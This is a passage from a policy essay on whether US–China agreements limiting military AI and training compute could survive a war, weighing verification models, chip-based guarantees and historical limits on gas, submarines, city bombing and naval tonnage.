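Data centres are a difficult case because they are easy to find but hard to understand from outside. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to a US–China agreement under which each country would declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them. To check that a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The monitor could then learn how quickly the other country can mobilise its computing power, where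 the bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security work. In a war, it could use this information to rank targets by importance.

The problem is worse when civilian and military work happen in the same building. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both kinds of use to some degree. Daley places data centres between missile silos, which are fixed and easy to recognise, and biotechnology, where the same tank might brew beer or grow a biological weapon. A single cluster of AI chips could run a chatbot in the morning and process data for an intelligence agency in the afternoon.

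Better technology may not help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that tools such as small satellites and AI can make both inspection and espionage more effective. A country also has to consider what an enemy could infer years later by running a better model on old inspection data. Daley proposes designing monitoring to show whether a country is complying while revealing as little else as possible, and letting the inspected country check what information leaves the site.

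Nuclear inspectors have managed something similar with a detector described in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). It distinguished two Soviet-designed missiles, one banned and one permitted, by the pattern of neutrons from their warheads. The missiles looked the same from outside, but inspectors could tell them apart from the reading alone. AI has no equivalent test that experts generally accept, and Daley calls it a conjecture that anyone could build one that would withstand a hostile state.

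War removes much of what made inspection tolerable. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the inspected state worries that the other side might use what it learns to attack. Once the two are fighting, the other side can do so immediately. A limited war might leave a little more room for inspection if both countries were sparing each other's homelands and wanted to keep doing so. But neither could be sure that this would last, and a data centre cannot be moved once the enemy knows what it does. The model does not directly cover inspection during a war, because the game ends when costly conflict breaks out.

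### Chips that report on themselves

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers fitting AI chips with a secure processor that could prove how the chip had been used or block forbidden computations. Inspectors would then need less access to buildings and the work inside them, but they would still need some because a government might tamper with the chips or build a secret data centre. The proposal also includes a registry of chip factories, chips and data centres.

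Aarne and Petrie also answer a charge that they take from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher: AI agreements would collapse because the reward for cheating is too great. Their model gives mutual cooperation a value of 1. Winning the AI race is worth U, and both losing and a catastrophe are worth 0. If d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and w is the chance that the first to cheat wins a race that does not, cooperation is stable when:

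U × (1 − d) × w < 1

They suggest that U might be at most 1.5, since governments may care more about keeping what they have than about dominating the world, and that d might be at least 10%. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the cheater has at least a 74% chance of winning. If the other side detects the cheating at once and races too, the cheater's chance should be close to 50%, well below that threshold, so the agreement holds.

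The reply works well in peacetime, but it is sensitive to the value of winning, U. If U is 2, the threshold falls to 56%, and a small head start would be enough to make cheating worthwhile. If war raised U to 3, the threshold would fall to 37%, below the cheat's chance of winning even with instant detection. The same happens if U stays at 1.5 but continued cooperation is worth only half as much to a country losing the war. A greater risk of catastrophe would help offset this. With U at 2 and a one-in-three risk, the threshold returns to about 75%.

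Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating defeat as equal to catastrophe is unrealistic, because most governments would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. Valuing defeat above catastrophe makes racing more attractive. If a country that cheats has a 70% chance of winning, then under their other assumptions cheating is worth 0.95 when defeat is worth nothing, so the agreement holds. If defeat is worth 0.3, cheating is worth 1.03 and the agreement fails. Their model also includes great-power war only as one of the catastrophes a race might cause, so it does not describe two countries already at war.

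The design of the chips would also matter in a war. Under a verification agreement, the chips only report what they have done, and a country that catches the other cheating can immediately stop complying. Under a ruleset agreement, the chips enforce the rules themselves, and changing the rules requires the signatures of the main members. No country could leave suddenly, but one that found a way around the rules could race ahead while its rival's chips were still bound by them. Aarne and Petrie think a verification agreement would usually be more stable.

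A ruleset agreement has a further weakness if its two main members go to war. To keep every chip up to date, each version of the rules might expire after about three months, and the chips would then lock down. An enemy could disable a country's AI chips by refusing to sign a renewal. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting either a single member or a majority extend the existing rules. If there are only two members, a majority requires both, so only letting a single member extend the rules would work in a war between them.

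### Limits that enemies can keep without talking

Some limits have survived wars without inspectors or negotiations. The economist Thomas Schelling explained how in *Arms and Influence* (1966), which Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) quotes at length. Enemies at war bargain mostly through what they do. Each side shows which limits it is observing and watches whether the other does the same, and neither can enforce the bargain except by threatening to break it too. A limit therefore has to be simple enough for both sides to recognise without discussing it.

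Schelling's main example is poison gas in the Second World War. "No gas" was a clear rule, whereas a rule allowing gas only against soldiers, or only in defence, would have raised questions about what counted. In Korea, the United States did not use nuclear weapons or bomb across the Yalu River into China, and its enemies did not bomb the port of Pusan or American bases in Japan. Rivers and national borders make good limits because they are on everybody's map, but ten nuclear weapons would be a poor limit because ten is no more natural a place to stop than eleven.

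These limits can grow stronger the longer they hold. Schelling thought that American restraint in Korea helped to establish nuclear weapons as a last resort. In *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) recalled that in 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow had called nuclear war within a decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals. By 2005, nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though Schelling allowed that this might have been more good luck than achievement.

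A useful limit on AI would need a natural stopping place, and each side would have to be able to see when the other broke it. Most limits under discussion fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

| Possible limit | Is there a natural stopping place? | Could the enemy see a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Only humans decide to use nuclear weapons | Yes | No, a launch looks the same whoever or whatever ordered it |
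| A human approves every strike | In principle, though approval can shrink to a two-second click | No |
| No autonomous weapons | Not an obvious one, because autonomy comes in degrees | Rarely, since the difference is in the software |
| No training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | No, another number would do as well | Not reliably without inspectors |
| No attacks on data centres in the enemy's homeland | Yes | Yes for a missile, often not for a cyberattack |

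The compute cap is the weakest of these limits. Its threshold is a technical judgement that better algorithms will make obsolete, and an enemy cannot see a training run the way it can see a bomber cross a river. Daley recounts that American and Soviet negotiators had similar trouble with numbers in 1963, when they disagreed over whether a complete ban on nuclear tests should allow three or seven inspections a year. They settled for a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground, a limit that each side could largely check for itself.

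Sparing data centres does best, although it restricts attacks on AI rather than AI itself. It might be hard to sustain if the enemy were using those data centres to help run the war. The rule on nuclear decisions is clear, but an enemy could not see whether the other side was following it, and so could not enforce it by reciprocity. The rule may survive anyway, because a government has its own reasons not to let software start a nuclear war and would gain little by cheating.

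Written rules can help even if they have no legal force. Schelling noted that the United States had not joined one of the conventions in use during the Second World War. With no time for diplomacy, it could either accept the rules already on paper or go without an understanding. The understanding between Trump and Xi on human control might serve the same purpose, but only if the two governments write it down first, because an unwritten rule gives their armies nothing definite to follow.

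### What the models cannot show

None of these models can give the probability that an AI agreement would survive a war, because nobody has measured the payoffs. Gan says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and strategic control. The models can show which changes would be dangerous and how they combine, but a small change in an invented number can reverse the result.

Knowing each side's payoffs exactly would not be enough to predict whether a limit would hold. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, mutual cheating is always a stable outcome, because neither side gains by keeping a limit alone. If both sides are patient enough, mutual restraint is also stable, and so are many other patterns. The mathematics can show that restraint is possible, but not that two governments would reach it or return to it after a breach.

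False alarms are another problem. Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring may miss cheating but never raises a false alarm, and Gan assumes that every report of cheating is true. In a war, intelligence agencies would make mistakes, and enemies would try to deceive them. If a false alarm had a 5% chance each month of ending the cap for good, the cap would last 20 months on average even if both sides complied. A more forgiving rule would make the cap last longer, but it would also weaken the penalty for real cheating.

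The models also treat each country as a single decision-maker with steady preferences. Armies have their own habits and doctrines, which the political scientist Jeffrey Legro found could matter more than the enemy's behaviour in determining whether wartime limits held. Researchers can use game theory to work out when armies would gain by answering restraint with restraint, but they need historical data like James Morrow's to find out whether armies actually do so.

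## Limits on gas, submarines and city bombing in the two world wars

The two world wars provide the fullest record of when enemies restrained themselves in return for the other side's restraint, and when they stopped. Between 1899 and 1939 the major powers agreed to limit poison gas, submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians from the air. The limit on gas collapsed in the First World War, but the main European enemies kept it on the battlefield throughout the Second. They abandoned the submarine limit within weeks of war breaking out in 1939 and the bombing limit within a year. All three limits restricted how weapons were used, so they are better evidence about a rule on human control of military AI than about a compute cap.

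### Gas, from The Hague to Loos

At a peace conference in The Hague on 29 July 1899, governments promised not to use projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The declaration fits on one page and provides for no inspections or penalties (International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*). Under its general participation clause, it would lapse in any war that a non-party joined, and a government could leave with a year's notice. Britain joined in August 1907, according to its foreign ministry's treaty archive (FCDO, 1907). Germany, France, Russia and Britain were all parties when war broke out in 1914.

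German forces first tried chemicals in shells, firing irritants at the British at Neuve-Chapelle in October 1914 and at the Russians at Bolimów in January 1915, with little effect either time (*Gas Warfare*, 1914-1918-online). The chemist Fritz Haber then promoted releasing chlorine from cylinders and letting the wind carry it. *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (Friedrich, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2017) attributes the decision to the deadlock in the trenches, the German army's fear of running short of explosives, and Haber's eagerness to show what scientists could do for the state.

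On 22 April 1915, German troops near the Belgian town of Ypres opened about 6,000 cylinders along a 7-kilometre line and released 150 to 168 tonnes of chlorine towards the French positions, according to Arms Control Law's *First modern chemical warfare* (2013). Friedrich and colleagues estimate at least 1,000 dead and 4,000 injured, while the magazine ChemistryViews reports more than 1,100 dead and 7,000 injured. The German high command had expected little from the attack, so it could not exploit the damage to the French line.

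Germany's defenders later argued that the attack was legal because the 1899 declaration covered only projectiles, and a cylinder dug into a trench is not a projectile. They also pleaded military necessity. The projectile argument fits the declaration's wording but defeats its purpose. It also does not address the broader ban on all poison and poisoned weapons in the Hague regulations on land warfare. The Swedish legal site lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899* describes the declaration as an application of that older ban to one weapon. AI agreements could have similar gaps. If a compute cap applied only to single training runs, for example, a government might split a large run into several smaller ones and claim to have complied.

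The French and British governments could have only protested, but Friedrich and colleagues recount that all sides gave up their reservations about gas. In France the army made the main decisions, largely without the politicians. In Britain, the belief that Germany no longer recognised any restrictions overrode both ethical doubts and the law.

Britain retaliated on 25 September 1915 at Loos, in northern France, by releasing about 140 tonnes of chlorine. In places the wind blew the gas back over the British trenches, injuring more than 2,000 British soldiers but killing very few. Britain had needed five months to produce the gas and train troops to use it. In terms of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Germany cheated alone for five months and gained very little.

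By 1916 both sides were firing gas shells, which the declaration plainly prohibited. The United States had never joined the declaration, so under the participation clause its entry into the war in April 1917 released all the belligerents from it. Hughes (2015), in *100 years on*, puts gas casualties for the whole war at about one million. Chemistry World's *International community produces the Ypres Declaration to reaffirm disarmament objectives* counts nearly 30,000 deaths. Older estimates reach about 90,000, mostly because they include large, unreliable figures for Russia.

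### The Geneva Protocol and its breaches

Governments tried again after the war with the Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925, which banned using "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and bacteriological weapons in war. The ban applied however an army delivered them, which closed the loophole about projectiles. But the protocol did not restrict making or storing gas, and it had no inspectors.

France, Britain and several other countries joined the protocol with reservations. They would observe the ban only towards other parties, and would stop observing it towards any enemy that broke it or whose allies broke it. In practice the protocol became a promise not to use gas first. The reservations also gave each government a reason to stockpile gas, since only the threat of retaliation enforced the promise. The United States and Japan signed the protocol in 1925, but neither ratified it until the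 1970s.

Italy, which had ratified the protocol in 1928, was the first to break it. From December 1935 its aircraft dropped and sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and civilians. The Italian government claimed this was a lawful reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities. Ethiopia was also a party but had no gas and hardly any aircraft, so it could not retaliate. The League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, had already imposed sanctions on Italy for the invasion, but they did not cover oil. The League lifted them in July 1936, after Italy had won.

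Japan used gas repeatedly in China from 1937, against an army with little ability to retaliate. In June 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt warned that the United States would retaliate if the attacks continued, but it never did. The British army also had reports that year which left little doubt about the attacks, but it decided to ignore them because retaliation might lead Japan to use gas in India.

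The protocol therefore gave the least protection to the countries that most needed it, because a promise that depends on retaliation protects only countries that can retaliate or have allies who will. If the United States and China kept a rule on military AI purely out of reciprocity, it might not protect a smaller country that either of them fought.

### Gas between the main European enemies

At the start of the Second World War, Britain and Germany exchanged pledges not to use gas first. Each thought the other might break its word, and both prepared for gas warfare. Neither used gas on the other's forces, though Germany used it to murder Jews and other prisoners in its camps.

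The restraint survived a series of accidents and false alarms. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) collects these incidents from British and German archives and earlier histories. During the German invasion of Poland, Polish defenders of a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas and killed several German soldiers. The German army correctly assumed, with little evidence, that the Polish high command had not ordered the attack. General Franz Halder stopped the German foreign ministry from using the incident for propaganda.

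In the summer of 1941, German commanders received five reports of Soviet gas attacks, and twelve German soldiers had mustard gas wounds. The army concluded that there was too little objective evidence, acknowledged that the Soviets might have dropped a single gas bomb, and took no further action.

The worst accident happened in December 1943, when German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari and hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. Gas spread through the harbour and over the town. The raid killed about 1,000 civilians as well as servicemen, many of them by gas. The Allies could have blamed Germany for the deaths, but they censored the news. When they realised they could not keep the release secret, they prepared a statement that called it an accident and repeated that they would not use gas first.

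At Anzio, also in Italy, a German shell hit an Allied store of chemical weapons and a cloud of gas drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander quickly told his German counterpart, who believed him, that the release was an accident. If the story is accurate, two armies used something very like an incident channel in the middle of a general war. Legro takes the story from Lord Ritchie-Calder, a wartime British propaganda official, so it rests on one man's recollection.

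Britain might still have used gas in the Second World War. In June 1940 British commanders planned to use it on German troops if they landed in Britain, which would have broken Britain's pledge. In 1942 Winston Churchill promised Joseph Stalin that Britain would use gas on Germany if Germany used it on the Soviet Union. This alarmed the British military chiefs, who had no way to check a Soviet report of a German gas attack. A false report could have started a gas war. Allies who promise to punish a breach of an AI agreement would face the same difficulty if only one of them could see the evidence.

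In July 1944, with German flying bombs landing on London, Churchill asked his chiefs of staff to consider using gas on Germany. They advised against it, partly because they wanted the space in aircraft for explosives and incendiaries. Germany grew more cautious as defeat approached. In early 1945 the German army gave its chemical stocks priority on scarce transport and moved them away from the front, to avoid giving the Allies an excuse to use gas. On 18 April an accident at a depot contaminated the surrounding 20 kilometres. The army then suggested telling the Allies where the stocks were, but Hitler refused.

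### Submarines and merchant ships

The rules on submarines were more precise than the ban on gas. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 required submarines to follow the same rules as surface warships when dealing with merchant ships. A submarine had to put a merchant ship's passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety before sinking it, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. The rest of the treaty expired in 1936, but the major powers, including Britain and Germany, reaffirmed these rules in a protocol with no end date.

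Obeying the rules was dangerous for submarines, which depend on surprise, have no room for another ship's crew, and are easy to attack on the surface. Germany nevertheless began the Second World War intending to comply, because unrestricted submarine warfare had helped bring the United States into the First and Hitler did not want to repeat the mistake. U-boat crews sailed with orders to follow the rules, and their commander, Karl Dönitz, repeated the orders by radio on 3 September 1939.

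That evening a U-boat captain named Lemp torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* northwest of Ireland and killed 112 people. Lemp later said the ship had been zigzagging without lights, like an armed cruiser. Legro reports that neither detail was true, that the evening was clear, and that the U-boat came close enough to see the ship had no guns. Even so, Legro thinks Lemp made a genuine mistake. Hitler and the head of the navy were so sure of their orders that they did not believe a U-boat was responsible. Only Dönitz, who had trained the crews to be aggressive and never miss a chance, thought it likely.

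Britain assumed the attack was deliberate. The two sides then abandoned the limit in steps, most of which appear in the 1946 judgment of the International Military Tribunal, the Allied court that tried German leaders at Nuremberg.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 September 1939 | Germany orders attacks on all ships, including neutrals, that sail without lights at night in the English Channel |
| 1 October 1939 | Britain announces that it has told merchant ships to ram U-boats if possible |
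| 17 October 1939 | Dönitz orders U-boats to attack all enemy merchant ships without warning |
| 24 November 1939 | Germany warns neutral ships that it can no longer guarantee their safety around Britain and the French coast |
| December 1939 | Dönitz tells crews not to rescue survivors |
| 6 January 1940 | Germany allows unrestricted attacks on all ships in part of the North Sea |
| 18 January 1940 | Germany allows sinkings without warning near enemy coasts wherever it could blame a mine, but spares American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ships |
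| 8 May 1940 | Britain announces that it will sink all ships at night in the Skagerrak, between Denmark and Norway |

Each side could point to the other's actions. Britain armed its merchant ships, escorted many of them in convoys and told them to report U-boats by radio. These were reasonable defences, but they made merchant ships part of the navy's warning system. A U-boat captain who surfaced to search a merchant ship risked being shot at or rammed, and aircraft might soon arrive. German submariners cited these measures when they argued for an end to all restrictions.

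Germany also broke the rules in ways it could deny. In September 1939 a naval staff memorandum proposed "silent approval" for sinking darkened ships if captains wrote in their logs that they had mistaken the ships for warships. Dönitz later testified that the navy never issued such an order, but Lemp had given much the same excuse. The January order about mines shows that German leaders were willing to hide their actions while they still cared about neutral opinion.

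### The American order and the Nuremberg judgment

The United States abandoned the submarine rules on its first day in the war. On 7 December 1941, a few hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the navy's chief, Admiral Harold Stark, sent the order "Execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". *Targeting Enemy Merchant Shipping* quotes the naval writer Theodore Roscoe, who wrote that American submarines set out to sink "everything that floated under a Japanese flag". The submarines sank roughly 1,100 merchant ships during the war and badly damaged Japan's economy.

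The American order was not reciprocity in the ordinary sense, because Japan had attacked without warning but had not waged a submarine campaign against American merchant ships. *Targeting Enemy Merchant Shipping* cites the historian J. E. Talbott, who argued that the US Navy had already decided on unrestricted submarine warfare before Pearl Harbor. If Talbott is right, the attack was the occasion for the order but not its cause. The United States was still bound by the rules and gave no notice of withdrawal.

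The American order became evidence at Nuremberg, where the prosecution charged Dönitz with breaking the laws of submarine warfare. Nuremberg.media's *Court Presented With Order Banning U Boats to Save Sunken Ship Crews* (2021) reports that the prosecution's documents included War Order 154, the German order of December 1939 against rescuing crews. The defence argued that a submarine's own safety came before rescue, and that aircraft had made rescue impossible.

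The judges of the International Military Tribunal declined to convict Dönitz for attacks on British armed merchant ships, but found him guilty of breaking the 1936 protocol by sinking neutral ships in declared zones and by ordering crews not to carry out rescues. They held that a captain who could not rescue a merchant crew had to let the ship "pass harmless before his periscope". They said Dönitz's orders were ambiguous and deserved the strongest censure, but did not find it proved that he had ordered the killing of survivors.

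The judges then left the submarine offences out of Dönitz's sentence. They cited the British order for the Skagerrak and written answers from Admiral Chester Nimitz, the American commander in the Pacific, who confirmed that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare there from its first day in the war. Dönitz received ten years in prison, according to *Sinking the "Fellowship of the Sea"*, published by the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC), an American association.

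The judgment left the law in force but removed most of the fear of punishment. If both sides break a rule, a commander on the losing side can hope for the same leniency, and one on the winning side may never face a court. Prosecutors would face the same problem after a US–China war in which both armies had dropped human control of AI weapons.

### From Roosevelt's appeal to area bombing

No treaty limited the bombing of cities in 1939, although governments had discussed rules for years. On 1 September, as Germany invaded Poland, Roosevelt asked the governments involved to promise publicly not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities, as long as their enemies also refrained. Britain and France agreed to these terms. Germany also agreed, although its aircraft had started bombing Polish towns that morning, and later in the month they bombed Warsaw heavily.

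The understanding held between Britain and Germany for about nine months. It became harder to keep once Germany attacked in the west in May 1940 and aircraft were flying over populated areas every day. On 10 May German aircraft bombed the German city of Freiburg by mistake, and German propaganda blamed the Allies. On the night of 11 May British aircraft bombed Mönchengladbach, in western Germany. Legro thinks the raid may have been accidental. On 14 May German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, and the next day the British government authorised a bombing offensive against Germany. Historians disagree over whether Warsaw and Rotterdam counted as defended cities, which the understanding did not cover.

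Germany did not retaliate for the first British raids. Hitler reportedly thought that someone in Britain had panicked during the battle for France, or that the RAF had acted without orders. Almost all German bombers were supporting the army and continued to do so until France fell.

The limit on bombing capital cities lasted until August. On the night of 24 August, twelve German bombers missed aircraft factories and oil refineries east of London and bombed the city instead. The raid did little damage and killed four people. Hitler had forbidden attacks on London, and the German air force sent the crews to the infantry as punishment. Churchill called for retaliation, and Britain sent about 100 bombers to Berlin. On 7 September Germany began the mass bombing of London.

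The German mistake may have been only a pretext for bombing Berlin. On 20 July Churchill had already asked whether the air force could be ready to bomb the city by 1 September. British intelligence may also have known from intercepted messages that Hitler had forbidden attacks on London, though the evidence is an uncorroborated interview. Another theory is that Churchill wanted to draw German bombers away from British airfields, but Legro finds little direct evidence for it, and the airfields were not yet in serious trouble.

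Britain then moved by stages from choosing targets within cities to attacking the cities themselves. In November 1940 German bombers destroyed much of Coventry, and in December the British government approved a raid on the centre of Mannheim as a reprisal. For most of 1941 British crews still had orders to hit factories, railways and oil plants, usually at night. That August the Butt Report, a government study of the crews' photographs, found that only about one in three crews who believed they had hit their target had come within five miles of it.

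Britain chose targets that crews could not miss, rather than stopping the night bombing or putting the aircraft to other uses. An Air Ministry directive of 14 February 1942 told Bomber Command to focus on "the morale of the enemy civil population", especially industrial workers. The next day the head of the air force, Charles Portal, specified that the aiming points were to be built-up areas rather than targets such as dockyards or factories. By the end of the war, Allied bombing had killed roughly 400,000 German civilians. The philosopher Michael Walzer later judged the campaign defensible only while a Nazi victory seemed close.

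The bombers' inaccuracy mattered as much as the desire for revenge. Because crews could not attack the permitted targets effectively, the government had to give up either the limit or the offensive, and it gave up the limit. A rule that a human must approve each strike could come under the same pressure if approval took longer than a battle allowed.

### Legro's comparison

The stakes do not easily explain the different outcomes, because Britain and Germany were fighting each other in the same war in every case. Both governments also wanted limits on all three methods at the start. Legro attributes the differences to organisational culture, meaning a military service's beliefs about the right way to fight. These beliefs influence what the service buys, trains for and recommends to political leaders, and whether officers treat an accident as a mistake or as a reason to escalate.

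The German submarine service had built its doctrine around attacks on trade and did not train its crews in the rules until the eve of war. The British navy regarded the battleship as the decisive weapon and placed little value on submarines. On 10 September 1939 one British submarine mistakenly sank another, which was the type of target its crews had prepared for. In December the submarine *Salmon* found the German liner *Bremen*, surfaced and ordered it to stop, as the rules required. A German aircraft then drove *Salmon* away. The *Bremen* was carrying troops, so *Salmon* could lawfully have sunk it.

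In the air, the two countries' roles were reversed. The British air force had taught for twenty years that bombing an enemy's homeland would win wars, and its first chief claimed that bombing's effect on morale was twenty times its physical effect. The German air force mainly prepared to support the army. Neither army liked gas. German officers wanted fast advances, and gas clogged supply lines and produced casualties who needed intensive care. British officers remembered civilian chemists interfering in the First World War, and the British air force did not want to lose funding for its bombs to gas.

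Legro compares culture with three other theories. The first is friction, the idea of the nineteenth-century strategist Carl von Clausewitz that confusion makes accidents unpredictable. The second is the security dilemma, in which each side escalates because it fears the other will strike first. The third is standard organisation theory, which predicts that armed forces will resist restraint and use whatever they have prepared. The table shows what each theory predicts and what happened, with "yes" meaning an accident or escalation.

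| Case | Friction | Security dilemma | Standard organisation theory | Culture | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British submarine sinks another | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| British submarine finds *Bremen* | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| German submarines | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| British bombing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| German bombing | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
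| British use of gas | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| German use of gas | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Culture correctly predicts the outcome in all seven cases, and standard organisation theory does so in three. Friction and the security dilemma each do so in two of the six cases where they make a clear prediction. But seven cases from one war are a small sample, and Legro knew the outcomes before assigning the predictions. Friction in particular is so loose that another scholar might have assigned it different predictions. One British submarine sank another, but this did not break any limit, so it is weak evidence of whether limits hold.

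The American order of 7 December 1941 is a harder problem for the theory. Legro notes that the US Navy, like the British, had neglected the submarine between the wars despite its potential value against Japan. The theory implies that the navy should have been slow to attack merchant ships, yet it changed policy within hours. The order is outside the main subject of Legro's article, which is accidents and unintended escalation, but it shows that a government can override a service's habits when it sees a large enough advantage.

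### Deterrence, usefulness and stigma

Deterrence is the most obvious rival explanation for the restraint on gas. Italy and Japan used gas on enemies who could not retaliate in kind, while Britain and Germany, who could, did not use it on each other in the Second World War. German leaders also wrongly suspected that the Allies had nerve gases like the ones German chemists had discovered. This is strong evidence that the threat of retaliation mattered. But Britain and Germany could also bomb each other's cities, and the threat of retaliation did not stop them from doing so. Deterrence also does not easily explain why Germany still held back from using gas in 1945, when Hitler had almost nothing left to lose.

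Gas may not have been very useful. Armies had masks by 1939, and gas slowed the attacker as well as the defender. But after tests in December 1939, British officers called it "a potential weapon of great value", and the head of Germany's chemical forces thought a surprise attack would have a large advantage. Its usefulness also depended partly on how an army intended to fight. Gas suited a static defence much better than a German tank offensive, so this explanation is hard to separate from Legro's.

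Military usefulness explains the record on submarines and bombing better than the record on gas. Germany could not challenge the British surface fleet, so its best chance of starving Britain was to sink merchant ships with submarines. Britain had less need to use submarines this way because its surface fleet had already driven most German merchant ships from the sea. After the fall of France, Britain had few ways to strike Germany except by air. In July 1940 Churchill wrote that without an "absolutely devastating, exterminating attack" by heavy bombers he saw no way to win. Legro replies that Britain could have used the bombers against the German invasion fleet or to protect shipping, and that Churchill had doubted the value of bombing civilians until he became prime minister and heard the air force's case every day. Both accounts are plausible, and historians cannot determine Churchill's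 motives from the surviving records.

The third possibility is stigma, the sense that a weapon is shameful to use. Public opinion condemned all three methods before the war, so horror alone cannot explain why only the limit on gas survived. The quality of the rules cannot explain it either, because the submarine rules were the clearest of the three and collapsed first. Legro (1997), in *Which norms matter*, compared how specific, durable and widely accepted the rules were, but found that culture explained the record better. Stigma may still have been somewhat stronger for gas. In the Pacific, American troops burned Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers, while some officials thought it illegitimate to use gas for the same purpose.

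Deterrence is probably the best explanation for which countries became victims of gas, and military culture for why accidents between Britain and Germany did not start a gas war. The two reinforced each other, since officers who disliked gas had good reason to emphasise the danger of retaliation. The wording of an AI agreement may therefore matter less than what the American and Chinese armed forces are training to do. Generals have little wish to let software launch nuclear weapons, so a ban on that resembles the ban on gas. If either military had come to depend on AI that selects targets for drones, a limit on such systems would be more like the limit on bombing.

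### Which limits came back

Governments rebuilt the limit on gas most fully. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans possession as well as use, requires countries to destroy their stocks and provides for inspections. By April 2015, 190 states had ratified it, according to Chemistry World. Iraq used gas extensively against Iran in the 1980s, and Syria used it after 2012. In 2015 the vice-president of the ICRC, Christine Beerli, pointed out that the ban on chlorine had not prevented attacks in Syria. The 1899 declaration is also still formally in force, with 60 parties, according to lagen.nu.

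The limit on bombing cities took much longer to restore. American bombers burned Tokyo in March 1945 and dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August, and American bombing destroyed most large North Korean towns in the Korean War. In 1977, governments finally agreed to ban attacks that treat a whole city as a single target, in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The protocol also bans reprisals against civilians. Britain and Germany had both used reprisal as an excuse for bombing cities in 1940. China has joined the protocol. The United States has not, though it accepts that armies may not deliberately attack civilians.

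Nobody restored the submarine limit. The 1936 protocol has no end date and no government has repealed it, but lawyers disagree about how much of it still applies. The San Remo Manual, a non-binding guide to naval law that experts completed in 1994, permits attacks on enemy merchant ships that sail in convoys escorted by warships or help the enemy's military intelligence. By that standard, most of the British merchant ships that Dönitz's crews hunted in the Atlantic would have been lawful targets.

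## Naval, conventional and nuclear arms limits ended by conflict

Treaties that limited the numbers of ships, tanks and warheads, and the inspections that tracked Iran's uranium, are closer precedents for a compute cap than the rules on gas, submarines and bombing. Only the Iranian inspections stopped because of bombing. The treaties had already been in trouble for years before conflict, so how much damage it did to them needs careful judgment.

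### Battleships between the wars

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. It capped the total tonnage of each country's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers.

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Share of the American limit | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
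| Britain | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |

No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions the five countries stopped building capital ships for ten years. In return for its smaller share, Japan obtained a ban on new American and British naval bases in much of the western Pacific. The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Governments reported the size of each new ship and otherwise relied on naval attachés and on the difficulty of hiding a battleship. There was some minor cheating, and several Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit.

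Article 22 let a party at war suspend its obligations until the fighting ended if it judged that the war affected its naval security. It only had to notify the others. The remaining parties would then try to agree on temporary changes among themselves, and if they failed, any of them could suspend its obligations too. After the war, all the parties would meet to revise the treaty. Even in wartime, no party could turn a ship due for scrapping back into a warship. The clause was sensible, but no government used it because the treaty ended while the five parties were still at peace with one another.

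Japan's navy had disliked the ratio from the start. In 1921 its experts wanted 70% of the American tonnage, but the navy minister overruled them. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to smaller warships and gave Japan nearly 70% in most classes. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi pushed it through against the naval staff's objections. A nationalist shot him that November, and he died of the wound the next year.

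In September 1931 Japanese army officers blew up a stretch of railway in Manchuria, blamed the Chinese, and used the explosion as a pretext to occupy the region. The cabinet in Tokyo had not approved the plan and could not stop it. In May 1932 young naval officers murdered the prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, and party-led cabinets ended. In March 1933 Japan announced that it would leave the League of Nations, which had condemned the occupation. When talks on renewing the naval limits began in 1934, Japan demanded equality with Britain and the United States, and both refused. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which expired at the end of 1936.

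The naval ratio might have failed even without the Manchurian crisis, since the Japanese navy had already objected to it for ten years. But the crisis probably hurt the treaty by strengthening the admirals within the Japanese government. In 1930 a prime minister could still overrule them, and by 1934 nobody could. This happened even though China was not a party to the treaty and none of the five parties was fighting another. A US–China agreement on AI could fail in the same way if fighting in a third country strengthened officials in Washington or Beijing who had always opposed it.

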